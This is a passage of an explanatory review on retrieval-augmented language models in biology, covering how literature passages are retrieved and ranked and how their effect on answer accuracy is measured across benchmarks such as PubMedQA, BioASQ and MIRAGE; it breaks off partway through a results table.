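# Retrieval-augmented language models in biology: how literature passages in the prompt change answers, and how that effect is measured

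## How literature passages reach a language model and its answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection of texts and adding the results to a language model's prompt before the model answers. A language model is a program that continues a text one word-piece at a time, and the prompt is the text it continues. The prompt contains a question, usually some instructions and, with RAG, extracts from documents. In biology those documents are mostly research papers, and a biologist who asks such a system about a gene gets a written answer with references to papers found in the search.

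### What a model knows from training

Training a language model adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word-piece in an enormous amount of text. The parameters end up storing a good deal of biology, so a current model can correctly explain what haemoglobin does with no documents in the prompt. What a model can answer from training alone is the model's own knowledge, which researchers also call parametric knowledge.

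Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described three problems with the knowledge stored in a model's parameters in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*: the model cannot easily revise or extend it, it gives little insight into where a prediction came from, and it can lead to hallucinations, which are statements or references with no basis in fact or in the model's sources. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* that the parameters stay fixed once training ends, while new findings and treatment guidelines keep arriving. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, holds over 36 million articles and gains about 2,700 a day, according to *Beyond text*, so a model whose training text ended a year ago has missed roughly a million.

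For example, UniProt, a standard reference database of proteins, lists the product of the human gene LENG8 as "Leukocyte receptor cluster member 8" and gives no function. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, a database of gene functions drawn from the literature, found five papers that explain how LENG8 works, all from 2025 and 2026. A model whose training text ended in 2024 has little information about the gene except its name. Leukocytes are white blood cells, so a model guessing from the name would probably describe an immune function, whereas the papers describe quality control of RNA in the cell nucleus.

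RAG puts text from papers in the model's prompt. A person can read, check and replace this text. Once someone adds a new paper to the collection, the model can use it without retraining.

### Origin of the method

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, gave RAG its name in 2020. Their collection was Wikipedia, in 21 million pieces of 100 words each. For every question a retriever, the program that ranks passages by how well they match a query, picked five or ten pieces, and a small language model called BART read each piece joined to the question. The system then combined the results:

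P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The system built by Lewis and colleagues summed the answer probabilities from the retrieved passages, giving more weight to passages the retriever rated highly. They trained part of the retriever together with BART on pairs of questions and answers. To test whether changing the texts could change the system's knowledge without further training, they replaced the 2018 Wikipedia with a 2016 copy and asked who held various political offices.

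Biomedical systems now tend to be simpler. In the workflow that He and colleagues describe, a program joins the question and the chosen passages into one text, and a language model that has already been trained continues it.

### One question, from the collection to the query

Most of the work of answering a question such as "What does LENG8 do to RNA in the nucleus?" happens before a biologist asks it. Someone has to choose a collection of literature and prepare it for searching.

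PubMed abstracts are the usual source of passages, the pieces of documents that go into the prompt. *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst, 2025) used 24 million PubMed records, each with a title, an abstract and an identification number (PMID). The abstracts average about 300 word-pieces, short enough for each to be used whole as a passage. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) used 18 textbooks, split into about 126,000 pieces of at most 1,000 characters, as an alternative to 16.2 million PubMed abstracts. Textbooks provide settled background, but they are useless for LENG8 because the papers on it are too recent. Full papers contain the methods and detailed results that abstracts leave out, but many are behind paywalls, and a whole paper is too long to make a good passage.

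A program has to cut each paper into passages. *BILBO*, a platform for analysing gene activity in plants, works through each paper section by section. It leaves out references, funding statements, figure captions and tables that are unlikely to help with interpretation, and divides the rest into passages of about 350 words without breaking a sentence. Neighbouring passages share two sentences, so that a remark near a cut keeps some of its context. A short passage can still match a query closely but lack the sentence that names the species. One remedy, described in *ViroBioTree*, is to search small pieces but give the model the larger block around each match.

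The next step is to write the query. The simplest query is the question as the biologist typed it, but this can miss relevant papers or return irrelevant ones, because older papers may use an alias for a gene and a short gene symbol may also be the name of something else. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman therefore search paper titles for the official symbol and its registered aliases, then filter out papers about unrelated genes whose symbols match an alias. A literature agent, a language model that searches, reads and searches again before it answers, can also write new queries between searches.

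### Ranking by shared words

BM25 ("Best Matching 25") scores a passage by the query words it contains. Each query word adds this amount, and the score is the sum:

rarity of the word × *n* / (*n* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length))

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and *k* and *b* are settings that the builder of the search chooses. A word is rarer when fewer documents in the collection contain it, so "LENG8", which occurs in very few abstracts, counts for much more than "RNA", which occurs in a great many.

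The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With the settings of Nourbakhsh and colleagues, *k* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, a word in a passage of average length contributes 53% of its maximum score if it occurs once, 69% if it occurs twice, and 92% if it occurs ten times. The length term reduces this contribution in long passages, where a word is more likely to appear incidentally.

BM25 is fast, and anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it. It suits gene symbols, where the exact string matters, but it misses synonyms. For example, a search for "cancer" doesn't match an abstract that only uses the word "neoplasm".

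### Ranking by learned similarity

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), at the US center that runs PubMed, addressed that problem in *MedCPT*. MedCPT has two neural networks called encoders. One turns a query into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an article's title and abstract. To score an article, the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. It can compute and store the article vectors in advance, so it only needs to encode the query at search time.

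The encoders learned what counts as similar from PubMed's users. Search logs from 2020 to 2022 yielded 255 million pairs of a query and an article that someone clicked after typing it. Training takes a batch of such pairs at a time and treats each clicked article as relevant to its own query and every other article in the batch as irrelevant. For a query vector *q* and a clicked article *d*, one half of the quantity to minimise is

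−log( exp(*q*·*d*) / Σ exp(*q*·*d′*) )

where the sum runs over all articles in the batch. The other half does the same with articles and queries exchanged. Minimising it raises the score of the clicked article relative to the rest. If people who type "cancer" often click on articles about neoplasms, the two end up close together, although they share no word.

That closeness causes a problem in molecular biology. Jin and colleagues warn that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7, a different gene with a similar name. Users also cannot tell from the score why an article ranked where it did.

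MedCPT also includes a re-ranker, a network that processes the query and one article together. The re-ranker is more accurate but far too slow to run on millions of articles. Stuhlmann and colleagues therefore use BM25 to select 20 to 100 candidates, then reorder them with the re-ranker.

### Merging two rankings

The alternative is to run both searches over the whole collection and merge the lists. BM25 scores and products of vectors are on different scales, so adding them would make little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed using only the positions, with each list adding 1/(60 + rank) to a document's score. Nourbakhsh and colleagues merge BM25 and MedCPT this way.

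In a hypothetical example, the search for the LENG8 question might cover three abstracts. The first, from a gene-mapping paper, repeats the symbol several times but is about where genes sit on a chromosome. The second, from an RNA export paper, reports experiments on LENG8. The third, from a paper on RNA decay, describes the same process without using the symbol, so BM25 does not list it.

| Abstract | BM25 rank | MedCPT rank | Sum | Merged score |
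|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA export | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 | 0.0320 |
| Gene mapping | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 | 0.0264 |
| RNA decay | not listed | 1 | 0 + 1/61 | 0.0164 |

The export paper comes first overall because both lists rank it high, though neither ranks it first. Without the 60, each list would add 1/rank, and the mapping paper would come first with 1.03, the decay paper second with 1.00 and the export paper last with 0.83. Cormack and colleagues included the constant to reduce the effect of a single list that ranks a document unusually high. They chose 60 in a pilot run and found that the exact value was not critical.

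This rule strongly favors documents that appear on both lists. A document ranked 61st on both scores 2/121, or 0.0165, and therefore ranks above the decay paper, which MedCPT ranked first. If only the decay paper contained the answer, merging could push it out of the prompt.

### The prompt and the cited answer

Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the top five passages from the merged list and put them before the question. Stuhlmann and colleagues print their full prompt, which opens with instructions to use only the information in the documents, expect the most relevant ones first, think step by step, and give the PMID of every document behind the answer in a separate field. The question comes next, followed by the documents, each with its PMID, title, text and relevance score.

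If the search found the right papers, the answer should resemble the account in Di Bernardo and Cheeseman. In that account, LENG8 joins the proteins PCID2 and SEM1 in a complex called REX, which counteracts the export complex TREX-2 and diverts RNA from nuclear export to degradation. The PMIDs are listed below the answer, so the biologist can open the abstracts and compare them with it.

The instruction to use only the documents is just more text in the prompt, and it does not prevent the model from using what it learned in training. The model needs that knowledge even to interpret a phrase like "polyadenylated transcripts". The answer can therefore mix supplied text with knowledge from training without indicating which is which. For this reason, researchers compare the system with a no-retrieval baseline, in which the same model answers the same questions with no passages in the prompt.

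The model generates the PMIDs along with the rest of its answer. Affinage automatically checks for cited PMIDs that were absent from the supplied abstracts. This catches stray references, but it does not show whether a supplied abstract supports the sentence that cites it.

### Uses in biology in 2026

Question answering is the most direct use, and much of the research on it relies on medical questions, including exam questions and patients' queries. Biology researchers use RAG more for annotation, which means recording what genes, proteins and samples are. Affinage covers 19,293 human genes. In this system, one language model extracts findings that rest on direct experiments, and another writes the summary from those findings without seeing the abstracts. *BRAINCELL-AID* (2025) annotates sets of genes that mark types of brain cell, and *ViroBioTree* deals with viral proteins. *Application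 of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* has a model identify the mouse strain or cell line behind a dataset and quote the text that supports its answer. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* describes RAG as an aid to curators of biological databases.

Some similar systems supply no literature. The system in *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fills the prompt with the output of programs that compare protein sequences and structures. Results from such systems provide little evidence about the effect of reading papers.

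AI tools are also used for evidence reviews, which try to gather every study on a question. Cochrane, the organisation best known for such reviews in health care, notes in its October 2026 seminar *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* that these tools are increasingly common in this work. The AI Search Evidence Wiki collects evaluations of several of them, including Elicit, Consensus and Undermind.

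Research agents treat the literature as one input among several. *Meet Biomni* (Xin, 2026) reports that Stanford's Biomni turns a plain-language request into a whole research workflow. OpenScientist, which Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) present in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and analyzes data. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) cautions that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

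### Where the process can fail

*Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* names retrieval quality, citation accuracy and interpretation as weak points of RAG. Followed step by step, the process has more:

- The collection may lack the decisive paper, or hold only an abstract that omits the decisive detail.
- Cutting can separate a finding from the sentence that names the species or cell type.
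- The search can miss a paper that uses another name for the gene, and the answer will show no sign of the gap.
- A high-ranking passage can be a distractor, a supplied passage that does not help to answer the question.
- The model can overlook the relevant sentence even when it is in the prompt.
- A passage can contradict the model's own knowledge, and the answer may follow whichever of the two is wrong.
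- The model can give a weak experiment as much weight as a strong one.
- A journal may have retracted the paper, or the paper may never have existed.
- A cited source may fail to back the statement that cites it.
- Readers may take the presence of a citation as proof and never open the paper.

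## How the effect of supplied passages is measured

Researchers measure the effect of supplied passages by having a model answer the same questions with passages and without them (the no-retrieval baseline), then scoring both sets of responses against known answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did this with five freely downloadable models, ten sets of medical questions and four collections of text. Because the model and the questions stay the same, a difference in the score should come from the passages.

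The comparison only works if everything else, including the model version, instructions, answer format and scoring, stays the same between rounds. Language models usually choose each word-piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues removed this randomness by making the models always choose the most probable word-piece. Researchers who keep it need to repeat each round to see how many answers change by chance alone.

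### Repairs and harms

Passages correct some answers and spoil others, and the change in accuracy is only the difference between the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 200 questions with these results:

| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong without passages | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

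Accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. The repair rate is the share of the 60 wrong answers that the passages corrected: 26/60, or 43%. The harm rate is the share of the 140 right answers that they spoiled: 20/140, or 14%. If A is the accuracy without passages, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × harm rate

which here is 0.30 × 0.433 − 0.70 × 0.143 = 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03, or 3 points.

The 3-point gain is the net result of changes on 46 of the 200 questions. With the passages, 26 answers went from wrong to right and 20 went from right to wrong.

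The gain could also be due to chance. McNemar's test, the usual check for paired results like these, uses only the 46 questions whose result changed. If passages made no difference overall, each of those would be as likely to be a repair as a harm. The test statistic is (26 − 20)² / (26 + 20) = 0.78, which gives a p-value of about 0.4, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about four times in ten. A common correction for small samples raises the p-value to 0.46. With the same proportions, it would take nearly 1,000 questions to lower the p-value to 0.05.

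Published rates can be hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a model drafts answers to general questions and then revises them with passages. With a basic retriever, revision repaired 9.3% of all drafts and harmed 3.1%. Counted this way, the rates in the example above would be 13% and 10%, instead of 43% and 14%. The "degradation rate" in *The Cost of Context* (2026), which deals with questions about images, covers only questions on which the model scored without retrieval, so it is closer to the harm rate used here.

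*Return or Revise?* also shows the value of reporting repairs and harms separately. Better passage ranking raised repairs to as much as 13.4% of drafts but left harms at about 3%. Overall accuracy would have reflected the improvement but not the remaining harms.

### When passages stop helping

The gain is zero when the repairs and harms cancel out, which happens at

A = repair rate / (repair rate + harm rate)

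With the rates from the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.433 / (0.433 + 0.143), or about 75%. A model that got 50% right on its own would gain 14.5 points from the passages. One that got 90% right would lose 8.5 points, because it would start with so few wrong answers that the passages would spoil more answers than they corrected.

Real rates vary with the model. A stronger model may be better at ignoring a bad passage, and the questions it still gets wrong may be harder to repair. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, tested models on 81 health questions such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?", each paired with web documents that argue for and against. Their figures allow the calculation for two related models, each given a document that agrees with the scientific evidence:

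| | Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a document | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Repair rate | 62% | 33% |
| Harm rate | 3% | 20% |
| Break-even accuracy | 96% | 63% |
| Accuracy with the document | 91.1% | 70.0% |

Meditron, a version of Llama with extra medical training, started below its break-even point and gained almost 9 points. Llama started above its own and lost 8, even though every document it received was correct. Both are small models, several generations behind the best current ones, so the numbers are out of date, but they show that one model's gain from passages is a poor guide to another's.

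### Controlled conditions

When an ordinary search supplies the passages, a wrong answer may be the fault of the search or of the model. Researchers can separate the two by choosing the passages themselves:

| Passages in the prompt | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| None | the right answers | the model's own knowledge |
| Correct | none | how well the model uses good evidence, with search failures removed |
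| Wrong | none | how easily the model gives up a right answer |
| Correct and wrong together | correct alone | how the model handles a conflict between sources |
| The same two in reverse order | the original order | the effect of position in the prompt |
| Correct plus irrelevant | correct alone | distraction |

Zhang and colleagues ran the first five conditions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 77.5% of questions correctly with no document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with a wrong one. With both documents, it answered 94.5% correctly when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second. Testing only one order would have made the model look either nearly unaffected by the conflict or fairly vulnerable to it.

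The prompt with a document told the model to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated a wrong document was following instructions. The result for wrong documents therefore doesn't separate instruction-following from context bias, which means adopting a wrong passage when the model's own answer was right. The prompt without a document told the model to use its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could have affected the results.

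Their p-values are probably too small as well. McNemar's test assumes independent items, but the 920 items cover only 81 questions. A model's answer without a document is the same for every item on a question, so one unusual question can count many times.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether unrelated documents distract a model from useful passages. They picked 100 research questions for which every search method had found enough information to answer, as judged by a language model that checked the passages. LLaMA-3.1-70B got 41% right without passages, 66% with the passages that BM25 found, and 26% when 20 unrelated documents were mixed in with those passages. The useful passages were still in the prompt, so the extra documents must have caused the drop. They also made the prompt longer, so it is unclear whether their content or the added length was responsible.

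To learn how a system will do in ordinary use, researchers need to run the real search, because none of these conditions shows how often it returns a correct passage, a wrong one or a distractor. Experts can then score the stages of the search one by one.

### Two common tests: PubMedQA and BioASQ

In *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) turned the titles of research papers into questions, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The model reads the paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. The correct answer is the one given in the conclusion. Experts labelled 1,000 of these questions.

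The original PubMedQA tests reading comprehension, because the model always gets the right abstract. To test RAG, researchers remove the abstract and let the system search for evidence. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) and *MedCite* (2025) both do this with 500 questions, which is too few to detect small effects reliably. In the example above, a 3-point gain on 500 questions would have a p-value of about 0.16.

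BioASQ is a yearly competition with questions written by biomedical experts. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) describes its fourteenth edition. The questions ask for a yes or no, a name, a list or a short summary. According to *SEMA-RAG*, the yes/no questions are often about links between genes and diseases or interactions between proteins. These topics make BioASQ closer to research biology than the medical exams that supply much of the other evidence.

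### Scoring fixed answers

For multiple-choice and yes/no questions, a program compares the model's choice with the answer key. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a model can get high accuracy by favouring the most common answer. In HealthContradict, the right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would be more accurate than Llama with a correct document in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which scores the "yes" and "no" answers separately and averages the two scores. Always answering "no" would get only 42% on that measure. BioASQ also uses macro F1 for its yes/no questions (*Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering*, 2026).

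Plain accuracy can be misleading. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored 40.6% on a Swedish translation of PubMedQA and Llama-3.1-70B scored 56.8%, although o3 did much better on Swedish medical exams (87.7% against 71.4%). Older models tended to answer "yes" more often, and "yes" was the right answer to an unusually large share of the PubMedQA questions.

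Answer format also affects measured accuracy. Moëll and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it left out the option label, such as "a)". They also counted refusals as errors, and one small Llama model refused 74% of the questions. In a paired experiment, this scoring could produce a false gain. If the model follows the format better when the prompt includes passages, its measured accuracy rises even if it doesn't choose the correct option more often.

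When a biologist asks what a gene does, the model has no list of options to choose from. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical performance fell by 39% when researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones. So it's risky to assume that a gain on a multiple-choice exam carries over to written answers.

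### Word overlap

The cheapest way to score a written answer is to compare its words with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then combines them:

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

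Suppose the reference answer is "LENG8 counteracts RNA export". The answer "LENG8 promotes RNA export" shares three of its four words in order and scores 0.75, although it states the opposite effect. "This protein keeps transcripts inside the nucleus" has roughly the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Such accidents may partly average out over many questions. *Classification Betters Regression in Query-based Multi-document Summarisation Techniques for Question Answering* (2019) compared experts' marks from past BioASQ rounds with two related scores, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4, which count shared pairs of words. Precision and the combined score clearly correlated with the experts' marks, but recall correlated poorly. *Revisiting Automatic Question Summarization Evaluation in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) found weaker agreement for summaries of biomedical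 questions, where the best automatic score had a correlation of only about 0.25 with human ratings.

The main problem is that ROUGE is unreliable for measuring small differences. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that when two summarising systems had close ROUGE scores, as they often do in practice, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was near zero. The study covered general summaries, but the problem applies here too because supplied passages often have small effects. The largest average gain in ROUGE-L that Nourbakhsh and colleagues found was 1.18 points out of 100, which a change of wording could easily produce.

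Even a large gain in ROUGE-L can partly reflect closer wording, because the metric measures how much an answer's text overlaps with a reference answer. On BioASQ summary questions, adding PubMed passages raised the ROUGE-L of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 21.65 to 27.43. The reference answers are also based on PubMed papers, so a model that copies phrases from the passages will probably score higher, whether or not its answer is more correct.

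### Experts and AI judges

Experts can recognise a correct answer even when it is worded in an unexpected way. In BioASQ, experts rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria after automatic scoring. But expert rating is slow and expensive, and experts disagree with each other.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

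Two raters who agree on 80% of answers have a kappa of 0.59 if chance would make them agree on 51%. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark short answers to German flashcard questions as correct or incorrect. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61, even though they could all see the reference answer.

Researchers increasingly use another language model as the judge, which marks each answer after reading it with the question and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the nine judges that Philipp and colleagues tried, agreed with the physicians' consensus with a kappa of 0.69, close to the 0.71 for a physician compared with the rest of the panel. However, each answer only had to fill a gap in a sentence, which is much easier to mark than a paragraph about a gene.

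Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, collected 134 studies that used such judges. Only some of them measured agreement with human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that agree | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The lowest share, 0.66, came from a task close to biological annotation, in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a database entry was the right match for a biomedical term, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Agreement also depends on how researchers count it. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

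A judge that is reliable on factual completeness may be unreliable on safety. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether judges can match skilled clinicians in rating the completeness of open-ended medical answers.

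Li and colleagues also note that judges may reward fluent, long or confident answers and may miss errors that a related model would make. Four of the five models that Philipp and colleagues tested as both answerer and judge rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. Judges also rarely abstain. Two of the strongest gave a definite verdict on every answer, while the physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder.

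Such biases can affect the result of a paired experiment even though the same judge marks both rounds. They would cancel out if the two sets of answers looked alike, but passages can make answers longer and add references, and a judge biased toward those features will give higher marks for them. Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling for length and not telling the judge which system wrote the answer. If the judge compares two answers side by side, they can also swap the order. Removing the references would help too, except where the experiment is about citation support.

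### Three ways to get a misleading result

The model may have seen the test questions in training, and PubMedQA has been public since 2019. Moëll and colleagues warn that such exposure can inflate scores on multiple-choice tests. In a paired experiment, it can also make passages look worse than they are, because it raises the score without passages and leaves fewer wrong answers for the passages to correct. If exposure raised the example model's score without passages from 70% to 85%, and the repair and harm rates stayed the same, the 3-point gain from passages would become a loss of nearly 6 points.

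A collection that suits the questions too well can overstate the benefit of supplied passages. Moëll and colleagues added passages to the prompt of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a Swedish medical exam, and accuracy rose from 52.15% to 65.57%. They advise caution about this result because they made the benchmark, so they knew what kinds of question it asked and could add text tailored to them. They think the experiment shows that added text can answer specific questions, but not that RAG improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use.

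The two percentages also seem to come from different sets of questions. Moëll and colleagues report that the experiment used 488 of the exam questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 488 gives the 52.15% scored without passages, while 279 out of the full 535 does. If that score comes from the full exam, the gain on the 488 questions could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 points, depending on how many of the other 47 the model answered correctly.

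PubMedQA has a similar problem when the collection is PubMed. The questions come from paper titles, and the right answers come from the conclusions of the same papers, so a search can find the original abstract with its conclusion included. Nourbakhsh and colleagues counted title words twice in their BM25 index, which should make such matches easier and may be one reason BM25 often beat MedCPT on these questions. A biologist with a new question cannot count on finding a paper whose title nearly matches it.

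Finally, a model can give the right answer without using the passage. In the example, 120 of the 146 right answers with passages were also right without them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, because their scores cannot show whether a model used the documents or relied on what it learned in training. One check is to replace the passage with one with the opposite conclusion and see whether the answer changes. Another is to ask about findings published after the model's training ended, such as the recent work on LENG8.

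### What researchers test in practice

Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed how 157 studies that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026 had tested RAG systems for health care. Their scoping review appeared in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in 2026 under the title *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*.

| Practice | Studies |
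|---|---|
| Tested only offline, outside real or trial use | 140 of 157 (89.2%) |
| Tested the search separately from the final answer | 47 of 157 (29.9%) |
| Did not check whether the evidence supported the answer | 116 of 157 (73.9%) |
| Tested how the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (5.7%) |
| Reported how far human raters agreed, among studies that used them | 26 of 94 (27.7%) |
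| Took steps against bias in AI judges, among studies that used them | 15 of 41 (36.6%) |

The second row matters most for interpreting a gain. Zhao and colleagues point out that when researchers score only the final answer, they may credit the search for an improvement that came from the wording of the prompt, the format of the answers or the habits of the evaluator. They may also blame the model for a poor result caused by how the documents were split into passages.

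Most of the 94 studies with human raters don't report how often the raters agreed. If two physicians often disagree about whether an answer is right, a difference of a few points between two systems may only reflect who happened to mark which answers, and readers can't check this without agreement figures.

Only two of the 157 studies were prospective clinical studies, which follow a system's use as it happens, and three covered systems already in real use. Zhao and colleagues could count only what the papers reported, so some teams may have run checks they never described. They also did not grade the studies' quality, so a study in the second row may have tested its search well or badly.

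## Accuracy with and without retrieved passages

Early optimism about RAG in biomedicine owed much to a February 2024 test. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) collected 7,663 multiple-choice questions, called MIRAGE, tested six language models on them with and without retrieved passages, and reported accuracy improvements of up to 18%.

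The 18% is the relative gain for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose average accuracy rose 11 points, from 60.7% to 71.6%. PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model, gained the least, at half a point. For each question, the system searched PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls (a clinical reference work) with four retrievers, merged the rankings and put 32 passages in the prompt. The models reasoned step by step both with and without the passages.

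Three of the five question sets come from medical exams and two from the research literature, and the results for the two kinds look nothing alike:

| Question set | Questions | GPT-3.5 without | GPT-3.5 with | GPT-4 without | GPT-4 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exam) | 1,089 | 72.9% | 75.5% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA (exam) | 1,273 | 65.0% | 66.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| MedMCQA (exam) | 4,183 | 55.3% | 58.0% | 69.9% | 66.7% |
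| PubMedQA (research) | 500 | 36.0% | 67.4% | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ yes/no (research) | 618 | 74.3% | 90.3% | 84.3% | 92.6% |
| Average of the five sets | | 60.7% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 80.0% |

With retrieved passages, GPT-4 scored lower on all three exams. Its average rose only because it improved on the two research sets, which contain 15% of the questions but make up 40% of the average. If every question counts equally, GPT-4's gain shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.4, and GPT-3.5's from 10.9 to 5.5.

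The large gains came on the questions most like those a biologist would ask. But a PubMed search can return the abstract that a PubMedQA question was based on, so biologists should expect a gain of less than 31 points on a new question.

MIRAGE also showed how much accuracy depends on the collection searched. When passages came only from StatPearls, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by at least 13 points on BioASQ and at least 5 on PubMedQA, whichever retriever was used. StatPearls covers clinical practice, so nearly all the passages retrieved for research questions must have been distractors.

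### Five open models in 2026

Nourbakhsh and colleagues returned to the question in June 2026, using ten question sets, seven of which ask for written answers. They searched PubMed abstracts, textbooks and two collections of lay material: 1.2 million public questions and answers from Yahoo Answers, and 112,000 patient queries with physicians' replies from the site HealthCareMagic. They used four retrievers on each collection, so each model was given five passages from each of 16 combinations of collection and retriever.

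On written answers, passages never raised a model's average ROUGE-L across the seven question sets by much more than a point. The gains were larger on BioASQ, where PubMed abstracts raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by nearly 6 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 7. BioASQ had just 80 questions, but it was the only set in which experts had written the questions around research papers. The other six sets consist largely of health questions from the public, and scores on them mostly rose or fell by less than a point.

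The multiple-choice results, all from medical exams and similar tests, were worse:

| Model | No passages | PubMed | HealthCareMagic | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
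| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

Passages lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. The paper's abstract describes the effect of retrieval as "typically within 1–2 points", which understates the small models' losses. The small models lost more than 2 points in ten of their twelve combinations, and Mistral-7B lost between 3.4 and 7.1. On MedMCQA alone, PubMed abstracts lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 72.6% to 61.3%. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, also lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with textbooks.

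The choice of retriever mattered much less. Averaged over the four collections, the best and worst retrievers differed by less than a point for four of the models and by 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

The losses may partly reflect the choice of test questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA without passages, while GPT-4, a far larger model, had scored 69.9% in MIRAGE. The two tests used different samples and prompts, but the newer model may also have seen many of these questions in training, leaving few errors for the passages to correct. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a literature search product, avoids older public question sets for this reason. It adds that once a model scores 95%, retrieval can add a few points at most, about as much as the score varies from run to run.

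Some of the changes in accuracy are also hard to explain by what the passages contained. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 89.1% to 81.1% with passages from medical textbooks in the prompt but rose to 91.7% with passages from Yahoo Answers. A public forum is unlikely to be more useful than textbooks for a licensing exam. Part of the difference may come from how the longer prompts affected the format of the answers.

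All five models date from 2024, and each always received five passages from a single search, with no re-ranking to remove poor matches. Stronger models may make better use of passages, although GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, was also less accurate with them in some tests.

### Relevant abstracts and distractors

To see whether poor searches were to blame, Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran their test on 100 PubMedQA questions, first with relevant abstracts alone and then with unrelated documents added. With BM25 as the retriever, the five models scored:

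| Model | No passages | Relevant abstracts | Relevant abstracts plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
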